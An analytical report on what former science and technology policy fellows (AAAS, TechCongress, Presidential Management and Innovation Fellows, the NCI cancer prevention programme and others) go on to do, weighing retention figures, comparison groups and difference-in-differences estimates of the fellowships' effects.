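# Career outcomes of science and technology policy fellowships, and what they imply for AI policy fellowships

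## What these fellowships are and how their outcomes are counted

A science and technology policy fellowship places a scientist, engineer or other technical specialist in a government office for a fixed term, usually a year or two. This host office may be an agency, a congressional committee or a single legislator's office, and the fellow works with its permanent staff on memos, hearings, draft bills and regulations. The best-known American programme is the Science & Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Newer programmes recruit software engineers and people who know artificial intelligence (AI), and some also place fellows in think tanks. Published accounts of what fellows do afterwards differ a good deal, partly because the programmes differ in design and partly because "staying in government" can mean several things.

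### Why governments take in specialists for a year

Congress votes on energy, medicine and weapons, but its staff has seldom included many scientists. Scribner and Shoaf, two officials of the scientific societies that set up the first fellowships, estimated the number in a 1977 magazine article, *Four years of Congressional Science Fellows*. Around 1971 Congress had some 12,000 staff, of whom perhaps 4,000 did professional legislative work. About half of one percent of those 4,000, or roughly twenty people, had training at the level of a PhD or a medical degree. Representative Mike McCormack said in 1972 that Congress could easily use 50 to 100 such people if somebody could supply them.

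Seven fellows went to work in congressional offices in 1973, according to AAAS's *Program History*. Four societies, including AAAS and the American Physical Society, sponsored fellows at the start, so Congress got their help free. Scribner and Shoaf valued the work of the first 50 fellows at $1.25 million, assuming an average congressional salary of $25,000. According to them, the founders expected Congress to start hiring scientists for regular posts once offices had seen scientists do the job well.

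From the beginning, the programme had two purposes, which insiders nicknamed "arrogant" and "humble". The arrogant purpose was to bring scientific knowledge to a Congress that lacked it. The humble one was to teach scientists how policy is made, so that they and their colleagues would understand it better. Fellows serve the first purpose for longer if they join a committee's permanent staff, but they serve the second by returning to a university.

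The American Political Science Association (APSA) began sending political scientists and journalists to work on congressional staffs in 1953. According to APSA's *History of the Congressional Fellowship Program*, the association expected them to go back to their jobs and to write and teach better about Congress. Their departure from Congress therefore would not have counted as a loss.

### How the main programmes differ

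An AAAS fellow must be a US citizen with either a doctorate in science, engineering or social science, or a master's degree in engineering and three years of professional experience. Federal employees cannot apply, according to Vanderbilt University's *Time to apply for AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships*. The fellowship lasts a year. Most State Department assignments can be extended by up to twelve months, according to the department's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Program*.

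Who pays depends on where the fellow works. Most AAAS fellows now go to executive agencies, which fund the fellowships but usually have another organization employ the fellows. USAID's *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* describes this arrangement for the 133 fellows who served at the American foreign aid agency between 2018 and 2022. The agency funded the fellowships and gave each fellow a supervisor. A contractor, All Native Managed Services, hired the fellows and ran the payroll, while AAAS handled recruitment and training under a subcontract. AAAS Fellowship Programs, Inc. (AFPI), an AAAS company, took over in 2022. It treats fellows as its own employees, and AAAS's *AFPI onboarding information* lists its pay dates, leave and retirement plan. Scientific societies and foundations pay for the fellows in Congress. IEEE-USA, the American branch of the electrical engineers'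 institute, gives each of its fellows a $95,000 stipend, and its *General Information* states that they are not employees of the society or of Congress.

AAAS's published figures for the size of its fellowship programme may not all count the same people. AAAS gives 281 fellows for the class of 2024–25. Its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) gives 148 for 2025–26, of whom 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress. Rashada Alexander, the programme's director, said in *Rashada Alexander Prepares the Next Generation of Science Policy Leaders*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, that 150 to 200 new fellows usually start each year and that a whole class comes to about 300. If the 148 are all new fellows, the intake has barely fallen, but if they include fellows in their second year, the class has shrunk by nearly half.

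TechCongress, a nonprofit, pays technologists to advise members of Congress and committees, as the scientific societies did with physicists. Its advertised stipends for 2027 are $78,000 a year for people early in their careers and $100,600 for those with at least eight years of experience (TechCongress, 2026). *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026) reports that the organisation placed 15 fellows in January 2026 and has placed nearly 140 since 2015.

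The Horizon Fellowship is the programme closest to AI policy. It is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit first funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Horizon places people who know AI, biotechnology and similar fields in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Applicants need no particular degree or policy experience. The call for 2027 fellows, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal*, offers salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Horizon pays the salaries, and the host organisation directs the work. Citizens and green card holders can apply, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a notice on the web forum LessWrong.

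In two other programmes, the federal government itself employs the fellows. The Presidential Innovation Fellows are experienced technologists, mostly from companies, who spend a year advising senior officials. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles procurement and shared services for the government, runs the programme. GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI* lists 21 fellows at 14 agencies in the class of early 2024. The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the Trump administration ended in 2025, took people with new graduate degrees in any subject and trained them for careers in the civil service. Its fellows included scientists, and it is a useful comparison even though it was not a science programme.

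The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that advises the state government, runs a smaller programme modelled on the AAAS one, mainly in the state legislature in Sacramento.

| Programme | Founded | Who is eligible | Who pays | Who employs the fellow | Length | Size | Conversion to a permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | 1973 | US citizens with a doctorate, or an engineering master's and three years' experience | Host agency; in Congress, scientific societies and foundations | In agencies, a contractor or an AAAS company; in Congress, arrangements vary by sponsor | 1 year, often renewable for a second | 281 in 2024–25; 148 in 2025–26 (possibly newcomers only) | No |
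| TechCongress | 2015 | Technologists with two or more years' experience or a new graduate degree | TechCongress | Not the host office, which supervises | 11 or 13 months | 15 in January 2026 | No |
| Presidential Management Fellows | 1977 (ended 2025) | People with an advanced degree from the past two years, any subject | Host agency | Host agency | 2 years | 850 finalists in the 2023 round; on average half of finalists become fellows | Yes |
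| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 2012 | Experienced technologists | Federal government | Federal government, through GSA | 1 year | 21 in early 2024; over 250 since 2012 | No |
| CCST | 2009 | Scientists and engineers with a doctorate | CCST, from donations | Not the host office, which supervises | 1 year | About 10 to 15 a year | No |
| Horizon | 2022 | US citizens and green card holders who know an emerging technology | Horizon | Not the host office, which supervises | 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term | Over 100 fellows and alumni in all | No |

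### Why conversion matters

Conversion is a legal route by which a fellow becomes a permanent government employee without competing for the job again. Presidential Management Fellows held posts in the "excepted service", the part of the civil service that agencies can fill outside the usual open competition. The PMF Program's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes the appointment as a time-limited fellowship that could lead to a permanent position. After two satisfactory years, the agency could convert the fellow but did not have to. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025) reported that those two years counted as probation, so recent classes fell within the Trump administration's order to lay off nearly all probationary employees.

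AAAS fellows have no such arrangement. 80,000 Hours' *American with a science PhD?*, a guide from a career advice organisation, warmly recommends the fellowship but warns that it does not lead to a government job by default. Fellows have to find one through the people they have met during the year. TechCongress fellows are in the same position. TechCongress would like them to stay in Congress, and its *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes the help it can offer: introductions, job-search workshops and a few sessions with a career coach.

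So the same percentage can describe different events. A Presidential Management Fellow stayed when the agency decided to keep someone already on its payroll, whereas an AAAS fellow stays when an office has found a vacancy and the money for it, and has chosen the fellow over other applicants. This difference would probably give the management fellows a higher retention rate even if both groups liked government equally. The management fellows probably liked it more, since they had applied for a civil service career, while many AAAS applicants want a year's experience and have not decided what to do next.

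AAAS requires fellows who come from a company to resign before they start, according to *Step 7* of its application form. An engineer from industry therefore has to look for a job at the end of the year, whether she wants to stay in government or return to industry. A professor on leave from a university has a post waiting, and that alone could make academics more likely to leave government.

### Staying, gaining influence and returning

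The outcome that programmes report most often is whether fellows stay, defined as either government employment or policy work. Government employment means a job in federal, state or local government, including a legislature. Policy work means a job dealing with public policy in any sector, including think tanks, advocacy groups and companies' policy departments. The two overlap, but some jobs fit only one definition. A former fellow who lobbies for a chip manufacturer does policy work outside government, while a chemist in a research post at a federal laboratory is a government employee who may do no policy work. Scribner and Shoaf already reported separate figures in 1977, with about 35% of fellows staying on congressional staffs and 45% in policy careers.

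A retention rate is the share of former fellows who work in government (or in policy, if the programme counts that instead) at a stated time after the fellowship. The rate depends on both the time chosen and the kind of job counted. Jessica Tuchman Mathews, a biochemist who was among the first AAAS fellows in 1973, went from a congressman's office to President Carter's National Security Council. She later helped to found the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, held a senior post at the State Department and became president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. She would be counted throughout her career in a measure of policy work, but only in some years in a measure of government employment.

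Gaining influence means having a real effect on what a government decides, during the fellowship or later. It doesn't depend on staying in government, since an outside expert can change a bill by advising a committee that trusts them. Staying doesn't guarantee it either, and a former fellow can spend twenty years in an agency without changing much. Influence is much harder to count than jobs. William Moomaw, an early fellow who worked on the Senate's response to the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, said that one person's contribution to a law is often impossible to recognise because so many people shape it. Arthur Silverstein, another early fellow, thought that some of a fellow's most useful work was stopping bad ideas, which leaves even less of a record.

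The third outcome, returning to one's field, means resuming the kind of research, teaching, engineering or business work the fellow did before. TechCongress says its fellows who go back to industry take more policy-oriented roles than they had before, so the same person could count as a return in one table and as policy work in another.

### What the fellowship itself changed

Suppose a town offers an evening class in Italian, and a year later half the students have been to Italy. People who sign up for Italian often already have a trip in mind, so to measure the effect of the class, we would need to know how many of the students would have gone without it. That unseen alternative is called the counterfactual. If we compare the students with their neighbours, few of whom went, most of the gap may be a selection effect, meaning it comes from a difference that existed before the class began.

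The same doubt applies to fellowships, especially because they select people for their interest in policy. The American Physical Society wanted its first fellows to have a "strong interest and some experience" in applying science to social problems. TechCongress looks at how applicants plan to use the fellowship in their careers. Such people might well have ended up working in Washington anyway. Mathews, who is better placed than most to judge, told 80,000 Hours that the fellowship launched her career, but she had already begun to look beyond the laboratory. In Pennisi's *Science Fellows Lend Expertise While Learning Politics*, she recalls feeling that she should see what she was missing.

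Finalists, the applicants who reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows, are a better comparison group than scientists in general because they also wanted a fellowship. But the selectors preferred the fellows for some reason, and if that reason also helps people get government jobs, part of the difference in outcomes still comes from selection rather than from the fellowship.

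There are three views of the record. The first is that fellowships start government careers that would not otherwise have happened. The second is that most fellows soon leave government, whatever they intended when they arrived. The third is that leaving is part of the purpose, because scientists who return to their fields bring back a working knowledge of how government makes decisions.

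## The view that fellowships start government careers that would not otherwise have happened

Supporters of this view start by pointing out that government jobs are hard to get. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), a policy brief from the People Lab at Harvard University, reports that the federal government takes 98 days on average to hire someone, more than twice as long as a typical private employer. In 2023 the government had nearly seven employees over 50 for every one under 30. Yet fellowships attract far more applicants than they can take. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Elizabeth Linos, who directs the lab, argued that plenty of capable people want to work in government and that the hiring process keeps them out.

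A fellowship bypasses much of the usual government hiring process. Candidates apply once instead of applying for dozens of posts, then spend a year or two working with civil servants who may later want to hire them. If access is the main obstacle, some fellows should have government careers they would otherwise have missed.

Testing this view requires a comparison group, and few programmes have one. Sciepura, Wall and Linos (2025) assembled one, and their article in *Public Administration Review* is the best evidence for the view.

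### Four programmes and their finalists

The researchers followed 2,141 people who applied to four American programmes, in 17 yearly classes. None of the programmes is a science fellowship. One was the Presidential Management Fellows programme. The other three are nonprofits: Foster America works in child welfare, Govern For America places recent graduates in state and local government, and the Public Rights Project places lawyers there.

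Linos and colleagues use finalists as the comparison group and call them "similarly motivated". Depending on the programme, a finalist in the study is somebody who got no fellowship offer or no placement.

The career histories came from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles. They ran from ten years before each application to as many as nine years after it. In total, they covered 31,153 person-years (one person-year is the record of one person in one year), or between 14 and 15 years per person. For each year, the researchers noted whether the person had a government job, had any job, or was studying for a graduate degree.

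### How difference-in-differences works

The simplest comparison would be to count how many fellows and how many finalists work in government after the fellowship. But if more of the fellows already had government jobs before they applied, some of that gap would be old. Difference-in-differences removes the old gap by comparing how much each group changed:

effect = (fellows after − fellows before) − (finalists after − finalists before)

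The figures below are invented. They show the share of each group that holds government jobs, for two equally sized classes of an imaginary fellowship.

| Invented class | Group | Year before the fellowship | Year after the fellowship | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Fellows | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| 2015 | Finalists | 15% | 30% | +15 points |
| 2018 | Fellows | 10% | 45% | +35 points |
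| 2018 | Finalists | 10% | 30% | +20 points |

Fellows in the 2015 class were 5 points ahead of finalists before the fellowship and 30 points ahead after it. Fellows gained 40 points and finalists gained 15, so the estimated effect is 25 points. In the 2018 class, the two groups started level, and fellows gained 35 points while finalists gained 20, for an estimated effect of 15 points. The average for the two classes is 20 points.

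The design is "staggered" because the classes start in different years. The analyst estimates the effect for each class separately, aligns the classes by years since they began, and averages the effects. Pooling all the classes in a single calculation is risky because it can compare the 2018 fellows with the 2015 fellows, whose careers the fellowship has already changed. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) credits the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna with showing that a staggered design can be split into simple two-group comparisons.

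A fellowship ends after a year or two, but under this method a person still counts as a fellow in every later year. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) uses the word "scarring" for treatments like this, which happen once and may have a lasting effect.

This comparison depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the fellowship, the share of fellows in government would have changed by as many percentage points as the share of finalists did. The two groups can start at different levels. In the invented 2015 class, the assumption means that the fellows' share would have risen from 20% to 35% without the programme, which nobody can observe.

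Ten years of earlier career history let the researcher partly check whether the two groups' careers were following similar trends before the fellowship. This check is probably weak for these programmes. Most public sector fellowships are meant for people with little experience of government, so many applicants had spent much of those ten years as students. The two groups could both have almost no history in government and still differ in what they were about to do.

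### What the researchers found

In the first year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank, but Sciepura and colleagues found that it remained statistically significant for up to eight years after the fellowship began, or six to seven years after it ended. The brief shows the later gaps on a graph but does not give figures for them in the text.

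The eight-year result is also based on fewer people than the first-year result. The article came out in 2025, so only classes that began by about 2017 can have eight years of data. Most people in those older classes may well have come from the management fellows programme, which dates from 1977.

The People Lab's project summary, *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, reports no clear evidence that the gap in government jobs arose because fellows were more likely to be working at all, or because more of the finalists had gone back to university. In the years after the fellowship, the finalists were instead 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting and law, and 6 points more likely to work in other private companies such as banks and software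 firms.

So the fellowships seem to have moved people between careers. This fits the access argument, since a graduate who can't wait months for a federal agency's decision might well take a consulting firm's offer.

### Why 57% and 30 points don't belong together

Of the finalists, 57% also worked in government at some point in the years after the fellowship period. Adding the 30 points to this does not show that 87% of fellows did so. The sum coincidentally matches a figure from OPM (2024), the federal government's personnel office, which reported that an average of 87% of management fellows had taken a permanent or fixed-term post after their two years.

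The 57% includes anyone who held a government job at any time over several years, while the 30 points is a gap between two groups in a single year. If six of ten finalists each worked in government for two years out of eight, 60% would have worked there at some point, but only 15% would be there in an average year. To make a proper comparison with the 57%, we would need the share of fellows who worked in government at some point after their fellowship.

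The figure limits how many of these careers "would not otherwise have happened". If finalists are a fair guide to what fellows would have done, more than half of the fellows would have worked in government at some point anyway, and at most 43% could owe their whole experience of government to the programme, at least over the years the study covers. For the others, the programme may have brought a government job forward or made it last longer. That would help an agency that is short of staff, but it is a smaller effect than starting a career.

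The shrinking gap raises a similar problem, because fellows may have been leaving government or finalists may have been joining it. The first would suggest that the fellowship's effect wears off, and the second that it mainly gets people into government sooner. Ahn and Kasahara (2026) point out in *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* that ordinary difference-in-differences can't tell the two apart. It compares the share of people in a job each year and ignores the moves in and out. Their method estimates those moves separately, and it would be useful to apply it to these data.

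### How many were management fellows

The brief gives one total for all four programmes, so the share of management fellows in the study is uncertain, but it could be very large. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the 2017 Presidential Management Fellows Program Application Process Redesign* (2022) gives an average of 429 finalists a year from 2017 to 2021, where "finalist" means anyone who passed the central selection, including those who later became fellows. Five classes of that size would come to 2,145 people, about as many as in the entire study. The three nonprofits recruit far fewer people, so management fellows probably dominate the results, unless the researchers had only a few management classes or could trace only some of the people in them.

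For management fellows, the first year after the fellowship was often their third year in the same agency. A 30-point gap in that year is impressive, but some of it may come from the conversion rule rather than from what the fellows learned or the people they met.

Linos suggests other reasons. A fellowship replaces many applications with one, gives each fellow a group of peers, and carries some prestige. These are all plausible, but she and her co-authors acknowledge in the brief that their study can't identify what produced the effect. They would like research on whether ordinary government hiring could copy parts of the model, such as recruiting people in groups or giving newcomers more support. If it could, the fellowship itself would matter less than how it recruits and supports people.

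### Whether finalists were shut out or walked away

Candidates who passed the central selection for the management programme had 12 months to find an agency that would take them, and many didn't find one. The PMF Program tells applicants in one answer that about 50% found a place over a ten-year period, and in another that 60–70% did over the same period. Government Executive (2015), a magazine for federal managers, put the figure at 70% for the class of 2014.

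Agencies chose among these candidates much as other employers do, by reading applications, holding interviews and checking references. So every fellow had persuaded a government manager to hire them, while many of the finalists had tried and failed. The study therefore deals fairly well with the objection that fellows wanted government careers more, but less well with the objection that they were easier to hire.

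On the other hand, many candidates seem to have missed out for reasons unrelated to their abilities. *Elevate and Strengthen the Presidential Management Fellows Program* (Corrin, Morrissey and Fabian, 2024), a Federation of American Scientists memo, attributes this to agencies hiring far fewer people than they had forecast, even though OPM selected only about 80% as many candidates as the agencies expected to need. Halfway through the 2024 hiring period, agencies had appointed 85 of the 825 candidates. Candidates who lost a place because an agency dropped its plans are a very good comparison group for fellows. The more of them there are among the finalists, the more of the 30 points we can attribute to the fellowship.

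The researchers' definition of a finalist does not mention people who turned down an offer. It may still include some who chose to leave, because a candidate who stopped looking would also end the year without a place. The PMF Program lists a job elsewhere and further study among the reasons candidates withdrew. A graduate who dropped out in the third month to take a consulting job may look in the data like someone the government failed to hire, even though she preferred consulting. Finalists like her would make the fellowship look more effective than it was.

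The wait for a place may have put some finalists off government work. Corrin and her co-authors describe the process as dispiriting and argue that candidates who don't get a place quickly are more likely to look for work outside the federal government. If so, some of the gap exists because the process discouraged the finalists. A person who had never heard of the programme might have spent that year applying for ordinary federal jobs.

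### When the groups start from different places

The management programme ignored previous federal experience in its central selection, but agencies could prefer candidates who had it. This is a statistical problem because the parallel-trends assumption can fail when people's past outcomes affect who receives a treatment, as *When Do Outcome Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* (2022) shows in simulations. One cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low figures to move back towards the average.

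In another invented example, the fellowship has no effect. Every year, 80% of the people who work in government stay there, and 10% of those outside move in. At the start, 40% of fellows and 20% of finalists work in government. A year later, the shares are 38% and 24%. The fellows' share has fallen by 2 percentage points and the finalists' has risen by 4, so a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly show the fellowship reducing government employment by 6 points.

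Ahn and Kasahara found a real case of this in a study of Norwegian inventors. Just before a change in patent law, university inventors were patenting at nearly twice the rate of others. The difference-in-differences estimate was that the reform cut their rate by 4.5 points, but Ahn and Kasahara found no significant change when they allowed for the different starting points.

This error probably doesn't explain the 30-point gap. In the invented example, the error cannot exceed the initial gap between the groups, and it makes the fellowship look worse if the fellows start ahead. A false benefit of 30 points would require the finalists to have started more than 30 points ahead, which is hard to believe of people at the beginning of their careers. The error could more easily explain the smaller gaps in later years. The whole estimate could also be too high if agencies picked people who were unusually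 attached to government, since those people would have returned to it more often than finalists with the same job history.

### What career profiles miss

Revelio's data come from voluntary, self-written profiles. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which uses the same data to study graduates' first jobs, notes that people without a profile are missing and that occupations where profiles are rare are under-represented. Compared with a national survey, its sample had too many business and communications graduates and too few engineering and education graduates. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that young and white-collar workers are also over-represented. This matters less here because most of the applicants were both.

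People missing from the data would matter most if they differed between fellows and finalists. Some government employees, especially in intelligence and defence, have good reason not to advertise where they work. If more fellows than finalists took such jobs, the study would understate the fellowship's effect.

Out-of-date profiles probably have the opposite effect. A former fellow who leaves government but doesn't update her profile for a year still appears to work at the agency. Revelio corrects its overall employment figures for such delays, but this doesn't identify which individuals have moved. The error is most likely in the first year after a fellowship, which is also the year of the 30-point result. By the fifth or sixth year, most people have presumably changed jobs and updated their profiles, so out-of-date profiles are a poor explanation for the remaining gap.

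### Scientists at the National Cancer Institute

The Cancer Prevention Fellowship Program offers a second comparison. It brings in about ten researchers a year, most of them with PhDs, to work for up to four years at the National Cancer Institute, a federal research agency. It is a research fellowship rather than a policy one, but like the AAAS programme and unlike the four programmes above, it mostly takes trained scientists who could have had a university career.

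*Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* (Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey answered by 189 former fellows and 52 applicants who had reached the interview but had not joined. Of the fellows, 87.9% did at least some work in cancer prevention, compared with 59.2% of the applicants. A 2014 survey, reported in *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues, 2015), found a similar difference.

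| | Fellows, 2014 survey | Applicants, 2014 survey | Fellows, 2024 survey | Applicants, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 119 | 85 | 189 | 52 |
| Any work in cancer prevention | 88% | 55% | 88% | 59% |
| Most of their work in cancer prevention | 52% | 15% | 49% | 31% |
| Employed in government | 50% | 28% | 39% | Between 4% and 20% |

The last figure is a range because Sherrer and colleagues withheld any count of ten or fewer to protect people's privacy. Of the 50 applicants who named an employer, 27 worked at universities and 11 at private companies. The other 12 worked in government or elsewhere, with no more than ten in either group, so between two and ten worked in government. The gap between fellows and applicants in 2024 was therefore between 19 and 35 points. Sciepura and colleagues' 30 points falls inside that range, but the cancer researchers did not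 adjust their figure for differences between the groups.

Career stage was one of several such differences. Only 59% of the fellows had finished their postdoctoral training between 2010 and 2024, against 92% of the applicants who gave a date, so the fellows' answers describe much longer careers on average. Sherrer and colleagues found that career stage did not predict whether someone worked in cancer prevention, which is reassuring for that result, but they did not run the same test for government employment. A scientist who joined an agency in 1995 and one who was looking for a job in 2022 faced different labour markets, which could explain some of the gap in government employment.

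Fellows were also far more likely than applicants to respond to the survey. A companion article on mentoring, also by Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues (2026), reports response rates of 72.4% for fellows and 16.2% for applicants, excluding people the survey team could not reach. Among everyone eligible, 53% of fellows and 9% of applicants responded. Applicants with good careers, or with a continuing interest in cancer prevention, were probably the most willing to answer a survey from a programme they had never joined. If so, the true difference in cancer prevention work would be larger than the table shows. But some applicants had turned the fellowship down, and a quarter had not completed a postdoc anywhere, so the comparison was partly between people who had made different choices.

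The 2014 survey had a better comparison group in both respects. It left out people who had declined an offer and included only applicants who had completed postdoctoral training elsewhere. After adjusting for age, discipline, type of employer and other differences, Faupel-Badger and colleagues found that fellows had five times the odds of working mainly in cancer prevention. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 2 to 13, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

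In the 2024 data, the benefit seems to depend on what people had studied. Among people without training in epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations, fellows' odds of working mainly in cancer prevention were about six times those of applicants. Fellows and applicants who had such training did about equally well, but only 16 applicants had it, so this may be chance. The pattern would make sense if the fellowship mainly helps people enter a field they are not already qualified for. However, many fellows took a master's degree in public health through the programme, so they may have got their epidemiology training from the fellowship.

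The cancer surveys also give some reason to doubt that finalists stay "similarly motivated". In 2014, 58% of the applicants who had left cancer prevention said that their interests had changed, compared with 14% of the fellows who had left. Only 14 fellows had left, so that 14% is two people. The applicants may have cared less about the field from the start, or they may have lost interest after the programme rejected them. If they lost interest because of the rejection, then part of what a fellowship does is keep people interested in the field.

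In the 2014 survey, the fellows' whole advantage in government employment came from the National Institutes of Health, which includes the cancer institute that trained them. It employed 39.5% of the fellows and 10.6% of the applicants, while the rest of government employed 10.1% of the fellows and 17.6% of the applicants. Faupel-Badger and colleagues suggest that fellows may have preferred government to begin with, or may have learned about government careers by working in an agency. If the second explanation were right, we would expect other agencies to employ a larger share of fellows than applicants too. The figures fit better with a simpler account, in which managers hire people they already know and fellows stay where they have colleagues.

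## The view that most fellows soon leave government

Sarah Schacht, who studies the government technology workforce, looked at how long technologists stayed in government after three programmes that placed them in agencies. Of 438 former fellows, 76 (17%) were working in government two jobs after their fellowship. That share is low if managers prefer to hire people they already know, because a year in an agency should then lead to many permanent jobs. Those who think most fellows soon leave conclude that governments work hard to recruit talented outsiders and then lose most of them.

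### What Schacht counted

Schacht collected the data while at the Beeck Center for Social Impact + Innovation. She worked there on building a lasting technology workforce for government, according to the Data Foundation's staff profile *Sarah Schacht* (2024). The results here come from FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*, an article for federal managers. The government doesn't track former fellows, so Schacht reconstructed their careers from what they reported themselves, LinkedIn, public résumé sites and other sources.

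She covered the Presidential Innovation Fellows from 2012 to 2019 and two nonprofit programmes, Code for America from 2011 to 2019 and FUSE Corps from 2015 to 2019. Code for America sent developers and designers to work mainly with city governments. FUSE Corps places experienced managers and professionals in a city or county government to work full-time for a year.

The share of fellows still in government two jobs later was 20% for the Presidential Innovation Fellows, 17% for FUSE Corps and 16% for Code for America. These differences are too small to rank the programmes. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme had recruited just over 135 people by late 2018, according to GSA's *Looking Back at our “Tour of Duty” in American Innovation*, so its four-point lead over Code for America amounts to five or six fellows.

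The programmes differed more in where the other fellows went. A larger share of Code for America fellows went to private companies, while former FUSE fellows were spread most evenly across kinds of work. The innovation fellows had the lowest unemployment. Within two years, about a fifth of all the fellows had become vendors, selling goods or services to government.

### How strict is "two jobs later"?

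The measure leaves out people who spent years in government and then moved on. Tyrone Grandison, a former innovation fellow, became deputy chief data officer at the Department of Commerce because he wanted to see his projects succeed. By the time FedScoop, a news site about government technology, interviewed him in 2018, he was in China on another fellowship. FedScoop presented him as someone who had stayed, but he might well count as a leaver in Schacht's figures.

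FedManager doesn't explain how Schacht classified fellows who stayed in their first job after the fellowship. Suppose one fellow joins an agency in 2014 and is still in the same post nine years later. Another joins an agency in 2014, moves to a second one in 2015 and leaves for a bank in 2016. The second fellow was in government two jobs after the fellowship, but the first has had only one job since. If Schacht counted people like the first fellow as having left, the 17% is too low and misses some of the most committed fellows.

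A count of jobs is also a poor measure of how soon fellows leave. Two jobs might span three years for a young developer and fifteen for a senior manager. The 17% figure is therefore better evidence that most fellows eventually leave than that they leave quickly.

Schacht found no public trace of some fellows within a year of the fellowship, so they could not be counted either way. FedManager quotes her as calling their number "surprising" but doesn't give it. Including them could raise the share in government considerably, but probably not to half. If the 438 fellows include the missing ones, another 143, about a third of the total, would have to be both untraceable and in government for the share to reach 50%. That seems unlikely for technologists, who tend to keep public profiles, even if a few had taken jobs in intelligence or defence.

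Schacht also had no comparison group like the finalists whom Linos and colleagues followed. This doesn't affect the claim that most fellows leave, but it matters a lot for judging whether the programmes failed. A rate of 17% would be a considerable success if 3% of these people would have been in government at the same point without a fellowship, but if 15% would have been there anyway, the fellowships would have added almost nothing. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for an engineer recruited from a software company, and the higher one for a FUSE fellow who had already worked as a government consultant.

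### What the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme reports

The innovation fellowship's own figures are much higher than Schacht's 20%. In 2018 its acting director, Ben Willman, told FedScoop that agencies had directly hired about 46 of its 122 fellows, or 38%. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *2020 Impact Report* put the share who "continue in government roles" at 53%. A 2025 post on the programme's blog, *PIF Fellows Reflect On Experiences*, puts the share of alumni who continue in government or return to it at over 50%.

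| Rate | Reported by | People covered | What counts as staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Schacht, in FedManager | Fellows from 2012 to 2019 | Working in government two jobs after the fellowship |
| 38% | Willman, in FedScoop, 2018 | 122 fellows, perhaps including some still serving | An agency hired the fellow directly |
| 53% | Presidential Innovation Fellows, 2020 | Fellows who had finished, probably 130 to 150 people | Continuing in a government role |
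| Over 50% | Presidential Innovation Fellows, 2025 | Alumni since 2012 | Continuing in government or returning later |

The 38% figure may be lower than the 53% partly because the 122 people in its denominator seem to be everyone the programme had recruited by then, including some who were still serving and could not yet have taken a job afterwards. If 25 were still serving, for example, the 46 hires would be 47% of those who had finished.

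The denominator of the 2020 figure is also uncertain. The programme had recruited at least 190 people, of whom 62 were still fellows, which leaves about 130 who had finished. But an archived page of the Presidential Innovation Fellows website from December 2020 refers to more than 150 alumni. The 53% therefore represents somewhere between 68 and 80 people. The 2020 report also describes the outcome in two different ways. Its opening letter says that more than half of fellows took "technical leadership roles", while its statistics page mentions only government roles, which would include an ordinary job in an agency.

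By 2025 the definition had widened to include people who left government and later returned. Kaeli Yuen finished a fellowship at the Department of Veterans Affairs, spent several years in the private sector, then returned to the department to work on AI. Yuen counts towards the programme's figure, but would count towards Schacht's only if the return was Yuen's second job after the fellowship.

Schacht's figure and the programme's could therefore both be right. If 53% of fellows took a government job straight after the fellowship and 20% had one as their second job after it, at least three in five of those who first stayed either had left government by their second job or were still in their first and so were not counted. Some of those first jobs were temporary. Several innovation fellows helped to start 18F, a technology consultancy inside GSA, and the U.S. Digital Service, which also hired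 people for limited terms.

Roughly half of this programme's fellows left government right after the fellowship, and most had probably left after another job or two. FedManager gives no first-job figures for Code for America or FUSE Corps, so their fellows may have left earlier or later than the innovation fellows.

### Why fellows might leave

Schacht offers four explanations, which FedManager describes as theories. The first is that a programme advertised as a "tour of duty" attracts people who want a career break or a change of direction. GSA did use the phrase in its 2018 article and again when it announced the 2026 class. On its *Common questions* page, the programme tells applicants that it does not facilitate permanent federal careers, although many fellows find government jobs.

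The effect of the advertising is harder to establish, because people's plans change. Charles Worthington left consulting in 2013, expecting a short interlude, and five years later he was chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Willman hadn't planned to stay either, but he ended up running the fellowship. FedScoop chose to interview people who had stayed, so we can't infer from their stories how often this happens. To find out, a programme could ask each new class about its plans and compare the answers with what people did later.

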